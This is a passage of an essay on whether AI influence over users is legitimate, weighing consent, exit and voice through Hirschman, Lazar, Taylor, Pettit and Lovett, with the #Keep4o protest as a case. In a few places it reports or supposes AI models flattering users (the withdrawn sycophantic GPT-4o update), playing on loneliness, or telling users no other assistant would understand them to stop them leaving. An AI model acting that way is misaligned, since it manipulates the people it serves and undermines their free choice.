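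On this account, a person can stay somewhere voluntarily without being able to leave. Puryear uses Locke's example of a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He is glad to stay, so he stays voluntarily, even though he couldn't get out. Puryear guesses that fewer than a tenth of people in the United States would leave if they could, and concludes that most of the rest are there willingly, however hard it would be to leave. If this is right, a user who is content with an AI service that is almost impossible to quit stays as voluntarily as a user who could quit in a minute.

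Puryear makes an exception for people whose wish to stay comes from brainwashing or something like it, which bypasses their reason. Pledging allegiance to the flag at school doesn't come close to that, so Puryear thinks the exception barely matters for states like the US. It could matter more for a product whose maker has tuned it to bring people back. The locked-room example also has a gap, because the man is happy with the company but that doesn't mean he has agreed to the lock, whereas the sign in Barbados worked because it mentioned the search.

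### Lazar's three objections to "ease of exit"

Technology companies might well argue that every platform has some competitors, so users who dislike how one is run can leave, and those who stay have accepted its rule. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers this argument in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He is writing about the systems people use to deal with one another, from social media and search engines to chatbots, which govern in the sense that they settle and enforce a community's norms. He has three objections to the idea that easy exit gives anyone the authority to do this.

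Lazar first objects that one person's consent means little when other people's choices have already fixed the outcome. For example, a neighbourhood app might promote posts accusing strangers of things, making the whole area more suspicious and every resident worse off by 10, whether or not they use it. The app also helps people find lost cats and free sofas, which is worth 2 to each user. A resident who stays is at −8 and one who leaves is at −10, so everybody stays, even though everybody would be better off if the app didn't exist. Their staying shows only that, given the suspicion, they would rather have the app's benefits than not. Lazar adds that some goods, such as a healthy public debate, belong to a group, so the group should decide what happens to them, not each member separately.

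The next objection is that exit matters only if the alternative is reasonable. Most people would lose so much by giving up all such systems that their choice to stay isn't meaningful, so the argument from exit has to rely on their being able to switch providers. But a choice between two awful providers doesn't give authority to either. For Lazar, a reasonable alternative is a provider that pursues justified aims, follows fair procedures and has a right to govern. To know whether an alternative is reasonable, then, we must already know what makes such power legitimate, which is what the argument from exit was supposed to explain.

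If exit did confer authority, bad providers could also free-ride on good ones. A careless company could say that its users could have gone to a careful rival, and so gain legitimacy from the rival's spending on moderators and appeals. Lazar thinks the careless company may even make good conduct more expensive, because of *network effects*, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it.

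Lazar's remaining objection is that the argument from exit treats power as a problem only for individual liberty. Someone who sets the rules for everybody else also stands above them, and the others don't get to shape the terms of their life together. A ruler who tells people to "take it or leave it" creates both problems, even if leaving is easy. (Lazar would base authority partly on people's ability to resist, which belongs with the case for giving them a say.)

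### Governing people and persuading them

These objections are strong against the claim that exit gives a company the right to rule its users, but it is less clear how far they apply to a chatbot that tries to change somebody's mind. Lazar separates governing from other kinds of influence. Software that blocks copyright infringement governs, because it enforces a norm, whereas a targeted advert is just an attempt to sell something. The demands for authority and fair procedure are strictest for those who govern, particularly when they settle disputes between other people.

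A chatbot can both govern its users and try to persuade them. Lazar argues that language models govern their users when they decide which requests to refuse, because they are interpreting and enforcing norms about how people may use them. The same model doesn't govern anyone when it argues for basic income. It would be odd to ask what authority it has to make that argument, just as it would be odd to ask this of a friend who argues with you at dinner.

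The objection about alternatives is somewhat weaker here. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's opinions can often do fine without any chatbot, so they don't need a second one with impeccable procedures. That may change if people come to need chatbots for work or public services. The point about hierarchy is also weaker, since arguing with someone doesn't normally put them beneath you. But unlike a friend at dinner, a company can argue with a hundred million people, all in the direction that a few executives chose. Lazar's idea that the stakes depend on scale and on how few people are in control seems to apply to persuasion as much as to rules.

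A defender of exit can also reply more generally that influence can be more acceptable without anyone having authority. Lazar uses "authority" to mean a right to govern that gives others a duty not to resist. Defenders of the graded view don't need to claim that users of a persuasive chatbot owe its maker that duty. Users may mock the chatbot, try to trick it or campaign against it. Defenders need only claim that a user who could easily have closed the window has less to complain about than one who couldn't. The point about hierarchy doesn't refute that claim, and Lazar's view that standards should vary with the kind of power involved is compatible with it.

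The reply also partly addresses free-riding. Suppose a careful company opens and its careless rival changes nothing. The rival's users are now less badly off because they have somewhere better to go, and the exit standard correctly reflects that. But the rival has done nothing to earn any credit. Users' ability to exit shows how much they have to complain about, and it is a mistake to treat it as a judgment of the company.

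Lazar's objection about other people's choices is the one the reply doesn't address, because that objection isn't only about the user. It is just as much a problem for consent.

### Unread terms and unforeseen influence

Consent has to be informed, and most users of AI services haven't read what they agreed to. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, contrasts this with medical and social research, where participants learn a study's aims, procedures and risks before they join and can almost always withdraw at any time.

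A company could answer with Puryear's view that ignorance excuses people only if they couldn't reasonably have known better. Simmons similarly accepts that a man who orders a meal without realising he will have to pay still owes the money if he should have known. But everybody knows that restaurants charge for food. If unread terms bind people at all, they probably bind them to the sort of thing anyone would expect, such as a rule against using the chatbot to harass people. A clause that lets the assistant favour its maker's business partners is not that sort of term, so a company that wants users to agree to it has to tell them about it.

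Even a user who reads every word of a consent form can't agree to an influence that nobody foresaw. Stone and Mittelstadt write about automated decisions, such as those on bail or university places, where informed consent may require knowing what data went into a model, how an institution uses it, and what is likely to happen to you as a result. They doubt that better explanations will ever make this clear to everyone. Informed consent is even harder with a chatbot that has learned to play on its users' loneliness, because its maker may not know this either and so couldn't disclose it.

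Exit has an advantage that consent theorists tend to overlook. Users have to understand an influence to agree to it in advance, but to leave they only have to notice that they don't like what is happening. If the company discovers the problem, it can tell users and ask for their consent again. Until then, leaving is their only protection, and it protects them from something they have neither agreed to nor refused. So exit is more than a sign of consent or a way to withdraw it.

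### Taking consent back

Locke thought that express consent to a government was permanent. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, when a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data, that person can withdraw it at any time, and the company has to tell them so before they agree. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a company that collects consent with one tap can't make people write a letter to take it back. Under the regulation, consent also isn't freely given if people can't refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it.

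Consent that is as easy to withdraw as to give is an attractive model for AI influence, except where people want to bind themselves, as Taylor's drinker did. A user who can switch on personalised advice with a button should be able to switch it off with one and keep the rest of the service. This model keeps the best feature of a nudge, which is that people can easily avoid it, and adds an actual decision to accept the influence.

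The rule, however, governs only the use of personal data, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that persuades people without using any. Companies can also process data on other legal grounds, such as needing it to fulfil a contract, and then there is no consent to withdraw. Where someone does withdraw consent, the earlier processing remains lawful, and withdrawal doesn't restore the opinions they held before.

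Kane doubts that opt-out switches achieve much even for data. Someone may turn off location tracking on social media but need it for ride-hailing apps, and companies can get the missing data from those apps. The user could avoid the tracking by giving up their smartphone, but would then lose touch with people around them. Kane calls both of these false choices. Losing touch with people is a barrier to exit, and it makes the right to withdraw less useful to anyone who can't accept that loss.

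### People who never used the chatbot

A user's consent can't cover how the influence affects other people. Suppose 40 per cent of voters use a chatbot, and it moves one in a hundred of them from one party to the other. That is 0.4 per cent of the electorate, but the gap between the parties changes by 0.8 points because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. This is enough to overturn a half-point lead. The 60 per cent who never used the chatbot then get a different government, and the ability to stop using it doesn't protect them.

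Non-users have not necessarily been wronged when a chatbot influences how other people vote. People have always had to live with the results of their neighbours' opinions, and nobody needs a third party's permission to persuade someone. A non-user who could veto such persuasion would have far too much power over everyone else's conversations. Non-users have a better complaint if the chatbot deceived the voters, or if one company decided which way to push them all. The users may have forgiven the deception or even agreed to it beforehand, but they can waive only their own objections, not their neighbours'.

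AI also affects non-users in less dramatic ways. Lazar expects people to spend more time with AI summaries of what others have said than with the others themselves. If you write a careful letter to your landlord, and the landlord's assistant shortens it to "tenant unhappy about heating", the assistant has changed how the landlord sees you. The landlord agreed to the summary, but you didn't and may never find out about it, so a better consent form for the landlord wouldn't help you.

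### When the stakes are high

Consent is voluntary only if people have reasonable alternatives to giving it. Stone and Mittelstadt describe how automated decisions can leave people without any. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses software to assess a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use similar systems. Or an alternative may exist but be out of reach, as when a school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. People with little money or social standing have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to be subject to systems they never validly agreed to.

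Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimize automated decisions that don't matter very much. People can reasonably go without a trivial service, so those who use it have a real choice. This brings exit back into the theory, because consent is valid only where people could have said no and lived with the result. Consent therefore suits a chatbot that recommends films much better than one that people must use to get their pensions.

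For political persuasion, the stakes are harder to judge. The user has almost nothing at stake in a single conversation about basic income, so by this test their consent should suffice. But enough of these conversations could change who governs, so the stakes for everyone else have to count as well. Similarly, Stone and Mittelstadt object to an early trial of GOV.UK Chat, which ran on ChatGPT, because it gave OpenAI power over the public's dealings with the government. A person who opts in can agree to use the service, but can hardly approve that arrangement for the country.

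Still, high stakes alone can't rule consent out. Patients consent to surgery when the alternative is death, and hardly anybody thinks their consent is worthless. It may count partly because the surgeon didn't create the lack of alternatives. Puryear quotes a later work in which Simmons says that consent given only for lack of options typically doesn't bind, "especially where others have removed those options" to compel it. The surgeon also has to be qualified and careful whatever the patient signs, so the signature doesn't have to justify the operation by itself. By contrast, a benefits agency that closed its offices and then asked callers to press 1 to accept its chatbot's mistakes would have removed the options itself and would be using the callers' consent to excuse bad work.

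## The case for giving users a say

A caller who can neither avoid a benefits agency's chatbot nor freely agree to it may still be able to get it changed. The Alaskan woman who couldn't reach Social Security by phone got help when a senator's office took up her problem. Complaints, protests, votes and appeals are forms of voice. People who would judge AI influence by voice ask whether users can change how a service treats them, as well as whether they can leave it.

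Hirschman thought that an easy exit often weakens voice, meaning people's efforts to change things by speaking up. This complicates any plan to protect users simply by making it easier to leave.

### When the most demanding users leave

Hirschman's theory starts with an organisation whose quality is slipping. Its managers can find out when customers leave and revenue falls, or when customers complain. If customers complain, the managers also learn what is wrong.

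Customers who care most about quality tend to notice first when it declines. They would also complain most effectively, because they know what good service looks like and will take the trouble to demand it. But if there is a better alternative, they are the first to leave. The customers who stay care less or can't leave, and they have lost the people who would have argued for them. With fewer complaints, quality may fall further and drive out the next most demanding group.

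In Taylor's retelling of Hirschman's example of parents who leave a failing state school, school funding makes the problem worse. A private school must cover its costs, so it has to respond when families leave. Losing pupils affects a state school much less. Hirschman suggests that a tight monopoly could be better in such cases, because the most determined parents would have to stay and press for improvements.

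The same could happen to an AI service. Suppose 10,000 people subscribe to a chatbot that gives legal advice. Two hundred of them check its answers and each report five errors a month, while the rest report none. The company cuts costs, the answers get worse, and 150 of the checkers move to a rival. The company loses 1.5 per cent of its subscribers but 75 per cent of its error reports. A manager who looked only at complaints might think the product had improved.

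AI companies have an advantage over head teachers, since they can test their models and study conversations without waiting for complaints. But tests mostly find the faults somebody thought to look for, and knowing about a fault doesn't give a company a reason to fix it.

Some organisations are glad to see their critics leave. Hirschman's "lazy monopolist" prefers a quiet life to keeping every customer, so it benefits when a small competitor takes the most demanding ones. Hirschman saw something similar in politics, where Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. An AI company whose other users can't easily leave might likewise be glad if its best-informed critics installed another system.

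Hirschman concludes that people should be able to leave, but that leaving shouldn't be too easy or attractive when decline begins. Under the exit standard, by contrast, an easier exit can only make an influence more acceptable. The earlier arithmetic supported that view because it was calculated for one user at a time and left out how each departure affects the people who stay.

*Loyalty* keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment. A loyal member stays longer than a comparison with the alternatives would justify, often hoping to put things right, and this gives complaints time to work. Frey and Schneider note in *Effective Voice* that, for Hirschman, people who think they have real power in an organisation tend to grow fond of it. The loyalty that comes from having a say also makes them more willing to speak up.

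People can become attached to chatbots without having any say over them. Someone who has talked to a companion app every night for a year may put off leaving it, much as Hirschman describes, but if nobody at the company is listening, the delay helps only the company. Loyalty can also keep people quiet, since criticising something you are fond of may feel like a betrayal.

### Taylor's reply

Taylor thinks Hirschman's readers forget the half of his theory that says a credible threat to leave makes complaints more effective. A company that fears losing its users may fix a problem before anyone mentions it. Exit and voice also worked together in East Germany in 1989. As more people left the country, others who wanted to stay protested for change, and Hirschman later wrote about how exit had set off voice there.

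Easier exit can therefore remove the best complainers and strengthen the complaints of those who stay. Taylor combines these effects to argue that protection for the weakest users first falls and then rises as exit gets easier. Suppose that switching assistants takes a confident user 10 hours and an unconfident one 40, and that neither will spend more than 5. Nobody leaves, and they all complain together. If a new export tool halves the time, confident users can leave. Unconfident users would still need 20 hours, so they have lost their advocates and can't threaten to follow them. If a transfer button then cuts the time to five minutes, even the least confident can leave or threaten to. Taylor claims only that they may end up safer than when everyone was stuck.

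Taylor adds that it is impossible to stop everyone from leaving. American parents have had a constitutional right to use private schools since 1925, and wealthier families can also move to a district with better public schools. Similarly, people with enough technical skill can usually leave an AI service, if only by running a model on their own computer. If so, the choice is whether everyone can leave or only people with enough money or skill.

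Taylor cites a 2013 Stanford analysis of charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. Poor pupils and those still learning English made significantly more progress in them than similar pupils did in traditional state schools. This is decent evidence that disadvantaged families gain when they can leave, but Hirschman worried about the children who stay behind.

Deciding between Taylor and Hirschman would require following the people who stay as leaving goes from nearly impossible to hard, and then to easy. Under both theories, the first change could hurt them. If the second hurts them too, Hirschman's worry is the more serious one, and if they recover, Taylor is right. A company could run this test by introducing a transfer button in some countries before others. It would need to track answer quality for people who never press the button, the number of complaints, and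 how quickly staff act on them. If quality recovered while complaints stayed rare, the threat of departures would probably be the reason.

Taylor's distrust of officials with wide discretion extends to laws that make companies give people a say, such as those requiring German-style works councils, where employees take part in company decisions. A regulator who made AI companies consult their users would have to decide which consultations were genuine, and might be hardest on a company whose chatbot had annoyed the government.

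That danger is real, but Taylor's remedy works only where people can be given the means to leave. The philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh, whom Taylor discusses, argues that workers must be able to dissent without quitting, because looking for another job is costly and they may not find one. Benefits claimants need a way to dissent even more, because a transfer button cannot give them an alternative to Social Security. Taylor accepts that voice remains extremely important for dealing with national governments, which most people would find hard to leave.

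### Resisting without leaving

Seth Lazar rejects easy exit as a basis for authority. He argues instead, in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, that those who govern others when the stakes are fairly high must allow people to resist them. Elections are part of this, but people must also be able to challenge the institutions themselves. If people could easily do so and choose not to, Lazar counts that as the minimal endorsement mentioned earlier.

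Lazar prefers resistance over exit for two further reasons. A ruler who leaves room for resistance admits that they might be wrong, and so treats people more like equals. Resistance also gives people a direct influence on where their community is going, while threatening to leave gives them only an indirect one.

Lazar argues that law allows resistance more or less by accident. Laws work mostly because people know about them and choose to obey, so they have to be public, and people can break them in protest. Software can restrict people who don't know its rules and haven't chosen to obey them. Lazar imagines an online city called Pre-Emptopolis where the software makes forbidden acts impossible. Its residents can't steal or hit each other, but they also can't stage a sit-in unless the designers have allowed for one. A chatbot that won't discuss a subject restricts its users in the same way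 on a smaller scale. A few skilled users may trick it into answering, but that does little for everybody else.

Protesters in a public square can see each other, and the risk each takes by turning up gives the others a reason to trust them. People mostly talk to a chatbot alone, so if it nudges a million of them towards the same opinion, each may think it was a quirk of one conversation. Before they can resist together, they have to find out that it is doing the same to others, perhaps by sharing transcripts or reading the results of outside tests.

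A lack of resistance is weak evidence of approval, for much the same reason that staying is. People may put up with an influence because they like it, because they haven't noticed it, or because they expect someone else to protest. Simmons's conditions for treating silence at a board meeting as consent would rule out most of these cases. The better argument for resistance is that when it succeeds, it changes the rules for everyone, including people who can't leave.

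### Complaints and votes

Frey and Schneider distinguish two kinds of voice. People use *affective* voice to move or persuade others, for example in an angry post. *Effective* voice, such as a vote, has a binding result under a procedure that everyone can see. They think online communities offer plenty of affective voice and very little effective voice. Buttons for liking posts or muting other users can feel like power, although they mainly change what one person sees.

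Some proposals would let members elect and remove the people who run their communities, or have randomly chosen juries act as moderators. A petition could become binding once enough people sign it. On Madrid's CONSUL platform, the city council has to consider any proposal that one per cent of the population supports. An AI company could similarly promise to investigate a suspected bias and publish its findings whenever one per cent of its users asked.

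But users may not want a say. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a change to its policies and said the result would be binding if 30 per cent of active users, about 60 million people, took part. About 600,000 voted, or 0.3 per cent. *Effective Voice* leaves open whether people were lazy, hadn't heard about the vote, or disliked both options. A threshold that high lets a company hold a vote with little risk of having to obey it. But without any threshold, 0.3 per cent of users would have decided the matter for everyone else.

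Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that the people who run an AI system must keep both exit and voice open. For exit, they would ask whether people can withdraw fully and safely, whether there are competing systems, and what happens to people's data after they leave. For voice, they would ask whether people have clear ways to make proposals, and whether anyone considers and tests those proposals. They hope for a situation in which anyone can leave, but enough people stay because they believe they can raise concerns when they need to.

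Dobbe and colleagues do not test this design principle on a working system, but there is a good reason to want both exit and voice. Exit can protect a user immediately, while a complaint may take months to have any effect. Voice can help the users who stay, and it is often the only option for people who never used the system but are affected by it. Dobbe and colleagues describe the balance between the two as a hard choice. In Hirschman's theory, the difficulty is that a company that makes leaving easy may lose the people who would have made the best use of its complaints process.

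### The #Keep4o protest

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. Within hours, thousands of users were posting petitions and testimonials in protest, many of them on X under the hashtag #Keep4o.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and coded it for ten themes. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent described relying on it in practical ways, for instance in a creative business. About 6 per cent did both, and more than half fitted none of the themes.

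Lai also wanted to know when people moved from grief or annoyance to claims about their rights. A program scored each post from 0 to 3 for words about losing a choice, with the top score for words such as "forced" or "imposed". It used separate word lists to find posts in which people demanded rights, consent or a say, and posts about friendship, loss or betrayal.

| How the post describes the loss of choice | Posts | Share making rights claims | Share speaking of friendship, loss or betrayal |
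|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Says that a choice was removed | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Says that the change was forced or imposed | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts in the bottom two rows were about twice as likely as the others to make rights claims, but not clearly more likely to speak of friendship or loss. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key reason individual grievances became a collective protest about rights.

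The evidence is too weak to support that. The 51.6 per cent figure represents 16 of 31 posts, and Lai calls the jump suggestive. Only 72 posts openly mentioned a lost choice, although the program probably missed some. Saying that a change was "forced" on you is also close to making a claim about rights, so the two may go together because they express the same complaint. Since every post carried the protest hashtag, the study can't compare protesters with equally upset users who didn't protest.

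The posts do show how the protesters saw their options. Few of them wrote about moving to another service, and Lai suggests two reasons. People had come to depend on ChatGPT for work and study, and many thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one user about their companion. This user could have switched services, but believed that doing so would mean losing Rui. Lai infers these reasons from public posts, which would include few people who quietly switched to a competitor.

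This fits Hirschman's idea that people speak up when they can't leave. Loyalty can also be odd with AI, as the protesters were loyal to the model but furious with the company. Nearly two in five replies in the sample were addressed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Within days, Altman acknowledged the feedback and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as a legacy option. The timing suggests that the protest worked, though Lai didn't study how OpenAI reached its decision. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The protest was affective voice, so it could win a concession but couldn't stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. Lai recommends planning for the end of a model's life, for example by offering archives, continued access, or ways to carry parts of a relationship to another model. These would give users a kind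 of exit they didn't have in August 2025.

### What say users have now

Chatbot users can usually rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and many services let them write standing instructions for how the chatbot should behave. The instructions give users some control over their own conversations but don't change the model for anyone else. Ratings can change it for everyone if the company trains on them, but users don't know how much their ratings count or what the model will learn from them.

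In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. Each user had only indicated which replies they liked, and none had chosen a flattering model, but together their ratings roughly amounted to that choice.

Companies have also asked the public about the rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed some of its published rules for model behaviour in response. Surveys like these can reach people who would never join a protest, but the companies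 chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

Even binding rules would leave much undecided. Lazar describes the first "constitution" Anthropic used to train its model Claude as a jumble of principles, some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. The principles overlapped, conflicted and had no ranking, so the model had to do much of the interpreting. Such a document wouldn't have settled how the model would treat a particular user, even if the public had written every line. People would also need a way to object to what the model does.

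Appeals give users a say in some decisions. Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's choices about what to remove. Lazar thinks its rulings often look reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he denies that it has any authority to govern, since it exists only because Facebook decided to create it. Appeals also need a definite decision to overturn, such as an account suspension, so someone whose chatbot has leaned slightly to one side over a thousand conversations has nothing to appeal. A Social Security claimant can appeal a formal ruling on their benefits, but not a chatbot's wrong answer about a deadline.

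### Who speaks, and what they ask for

Voice favours people who are organised. Taylor makes this point about governments, where a small group with a lot to gain will lobby hard for a subsidy that costs everyone else too little for them to oppose it. If an AI company consulted the public on whether its assistant may recommend partners' products, the partners would all reply. Most users would lose only a few pence each from bad recommendations, so they wouldn't bother to reply.

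The #Keep4o posts were also lopsided, with the ten busiest of 381 accounts writing 28 per cent of them. That doesn't make the protesters wrong. They may have been the people with the most to lose, and a referendum of all ChatGPT users would have outvoted them. They were also mostly asking to keep an option for themselves, which nobody else would have to use. Organised groups deserve more suspicion when they want to change how a chatbot treats other people. For those questions, a randomly chosen jury would be harder to pack than an open consultation.

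Users may also ask for an influence that is bad for them. Some #Keep4o posts credited the model with relieving anxiety or depression, while others may have come from people who missed being agreed with. A company can't tell these motives apart by counting posts. Ignoring such requests would be condescending, but a company that simply gives users what they ask for may train another sycophantic model.

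A vote can also impose an influence on the people who lose it. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's users vote that it should argue for lower immigration whenever the subject comes up. The other 40 per cent had a say, but it didn't protect them from those arguments. If the assistant were an app, they could ask for a switch to turn the arguments off, or they could leave, but they could do neither if it ran a benefits line.

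## The case for limiting unequal power

The callers who lost that vote would still have a complaint if the benefits agency ignored the result and kept its chatbot neutral. The agency could rewrite the chatbot's instructions next week, and callers could neither stop it nor take their claims elsewhere. Republican philosophers think that being subject to such power makes people less free, even if no harm follows. They would judge an AI's influence by how much unchecked power its controller has over users.

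### The kind master

If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, a slave with a kindly master has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, by this definition, a slave who learns to read the master's moods and stay on the master's good side becomes freer as the interference decreases each year. Yet the master may still use the whip at any time. Republicans answer that the slave is only getting better at coping. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

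Republican political theorists treat domination as a matter of degree, and cases much milder than slavery, including some uses of chatbots, can have the same structure. If a chatbot keeps slipping in product recommendations, some users will learn to phrase their questions to avoid them. Those users are better off, but the company can still change the chatbot at any time, and they will then have to learn again.

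In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit compares the republican idea of freedom with two rivals. For Thomas Hobbes, you are unfree only when something stops you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin saw that, on this view, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, so he required all of a person's options to be open, including those they don't want. Pettit also requires that nobody be able to close those options at will.

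Under Hobbes's definition of freedom, a companion-app user who never wants to leave is free to leave even if the company has made leaving impossible. Berlin would require that the user be able to leave, even if they never do. Pettit would also ask whether the company could take that ability away.

Pettit counts manipulation as interference. In his account, you can interfere with a choice by removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading the person about it. A company could interfere with a user's choice to leave in each of these ways. It could block users from exporting their chats, charge them for the export, or let its chatbot tell them that no other assistant would understand them.

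Pettit's rule of thumb for how much protection is enough is the *eyeball test*. By this test, people are free if they can look one another in the eye without any reason for fear or deference because one has the power to interfere with the other. Some may still be rich enough to travel by private plane. For a user and a company, a similar test is whether the user could criticise the company in public without worrying about the account that holds two years of their work.

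### Lovett's three elements

The political theorist Frank Lovett analyzed domination in a 2010 book. As *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) explains, Lovett thinks one party dominates another when the weaker party depends on their relationship, the stronger party has more power within it, and that power is arbitrary. A party depends on a relationship if leaving would be unreasonably burdensome, even if it is able to leave. For Lovett, power is arbitrary when no effective and publicly known rules constrain it.

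| | Cost of leaving | Imbalance of power | Checks on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone arguing with a chatbot at home | Very low | Large | Few |
| Someone deeply attached to a companion app | High | Large | Few |
| A claimant who gets a formal ruling on their benefits | Very high | Large | Appeals |
| A claimant who gets an answer from the agency's chatbot | Very high | Large | Few |

Lovett treats all three elements as necessary for domination. On this view, if you could leave without losing anything important, nobody would dominate you, however powerful and capricious they were. That gives exit a bigger role than its critics usually allow. But constraining the power over people who can't leave can also protect them. Although claimants will always depend on the benefits agency, it could publish the chatbot's instructions, keep a record of each call, and honour any wrong deadline the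 chatbot gives. The last row of the table would then look much more like the one above it.

It is harder to say when the burden of leaving is unreasonable. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* (Bryan, 2022) discusses a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that an alternative is unacceptable only if it is both worse than what you have and particularly bad. Swapping an excellent assistant for a decent one would be worse but not particularly bad, while going without a pension would be both.

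According to *‘I’m Outta Here’* (2021), an article on exit in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, Lovett suggests measuring people's dependence by how much they *think* they would lose by leaving. This makes some sense, because a user who believes that moving would take weeks will put up with a lot, even if it would really take ten minutes. But it understates the dependence of a contented user who doesn't know that their chat history can't be moved. A regulator should probably count both what users think they would lose and what they would actually lose.

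Republicans also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Lovett thinks that impartially enforced public rules are enough to stop power from being arbitrary. Blunt's counterexample is a gunman who demands your money or your life, and whose accomplice will club him if he shoots you after you have paid. You know the rule, and someone impartial enforces it, but you had no part in making it. Lovett's view also implies that an apartheid state with scrupulously fair courts would not hold arbitrary power. Lovett accepts this and says such a state is unjust for other reasons.

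Pettit wants the people under a power to control it themselves. Hamilton recalls that Pettit's early name for this control was *antipower*. Lovett might be satisfied if a company published its chatbot's rules and paid an outside auditor to enforce them. Pettit would also want users to be able to challenge the rules, which again raises the difficulties of giving users a say.

In later work, Lovett dropped the requirement that power be unequal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the change to an example by Andreas Schmidt, in which two equally skilled gunslingers are each at the other's mercy. The example counts against the view that inequality is the whole problem. Similarly, if everyone had an equally persuasive AI agent trying to influence everyone else, no one would be safe.

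### When the stronger party can leave

Robert Taylor's example of no-fault divorce has already shown that a right to leave can help the wrong person. *‘I’m Outta Here’* argues more generally that power is relative, so making it easier for one person to leave can make the other more dependent. In a country where women can find little paid work and there is no social insurance, making divorce easy and ending the duty to support a former spouse gives a wife more reason to keep her husband happy.

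Rich people can use the same leverage against a whole country. If they can easily move abroad with their money, governments have to worry about losing tax revenue, so the threat of leaving gives the rich a say over tax law that other citizens don't have. Pettit would make such moves more expensive. One way is to tax citizens wherever they live, as the United States does. They can still leave, but threatening to do so gives them less influence over tax law.

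Swedish inheritance law limits parents' power over their children. Parents can't completely disinherit a child, because the children are entitled to at least half of the estate between them, even as adults and whatever the will says. A son who joins a religion his parents detest may lose their affection, but he keeps his share of that half, so he has less to lose by breaking with them.

AI companies can leave their users too, by withdrawing a model or closing an account. If a company has a million users who all pay the same fee, it loses a millionth of its revenue when one of them cancels. When the company retires the model they use, each user may have to spend 20 hours rebuilding their context in the replacement, or may lose years of it for good. A contract that let either side leave at any time would therefore mostly favour the company, even though it would look fair.

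The article's rule of thumb is that leaving should generally be harder for the stronger party. An AI company might have to give notice before it withdraws a model, run the old and new models side by side for a while, and hand over each user's history in a form that other assistants can read. The article also argues that easy exit should come first when people's freedom depends on changing their situation, as in an unhappy marriage. When their freedom depends on keeping what they have, exit should be harder and voice should come first. The #Keep4o protesters were in the second position because they wanted GPT-4o to stay, and their existing right to leave ChatGPT didn't help them achieve that.

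Such duties could backfire. A company that has to support every model for years may charge more or release fewer models. Sometimes a company should withdraw a model quickly, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An exception for harmful models would allow this, provided somebody other than the company decides when it applies. Otherwise the company could avoid the duty by calling any model harmful.

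### Which advantages leaving offsets

A company that runs a chatbot has several advantages over its users, and a user who leaves escapes some of those advantages much more fully than others.

The company knows more about the user than the user knows about the company. A user who leaves stops adding to that knowledge, but the company may keep what it has and can fill gaps by studying other people. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) describes software that learns from some people's data how to predict private facts about everyone else, such as their sexuality, from harmless details like the music they play. Data on a fifth of the population can be enough. Once that many people have shared their data, a user gains almost nothing by withholding their own, unless they give up the internet.

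The company may also be *better at persuading*. Leaving protects users well while they can recognise the persuasion, but it works poorly if the chatbot uses the same skill to weaken their wish to leave.

The company *controls the setting*, including what the chatbot mentions first, what it remembers, and when it sends a reminder. Benn and Lazar's example of this is a casino with no clocks on the walls. Leaving works better against this advantage than against the company's others, because a user who goes elsewhere is no longer in a setting the company controls. But the company also designed the process for leaving, including where the button is.

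An AI company can reach far more people than any user could, and one user leaving barely changes that. If a company's AI talks to a hundred million people and one of them leaves, it still talks to the other 99,999,999, some of whom will vote in the same elections as the person who left.

The company can usually end the relationship more easily than the user can. Making it easier for users to leave narrows this gap, as long as the same reform doesn't make it even easier for the company to drop them.

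So better exit is the right remedy for only some of these advantages. To counter the company's knowledge, users need a right to have their data deleted and limits on what anyone may infer about them from other people's data. A sensible way to counter its reach would be to impose duties that grow with the number of users, such as outside tests for political slant that would be required of a chatbot with a hundred million users but not of a hobbyist's.

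### Small wrongs and large powers

Benn and Lazar give a reason to worry more about these larger advantages than about what happens to any one user. They study *automated influence*, the use of AI to gather people's data and steer their behaviour with it, as in targeted advertising and recommended videos. They distinguish objections about how a company treats an individual from *structural* objections, which concern the distribution of power and knowledge that results from all these dealings together. For each of the three usual complaints (privacy, exploitation and manipulation), they think the structural version is stronger.

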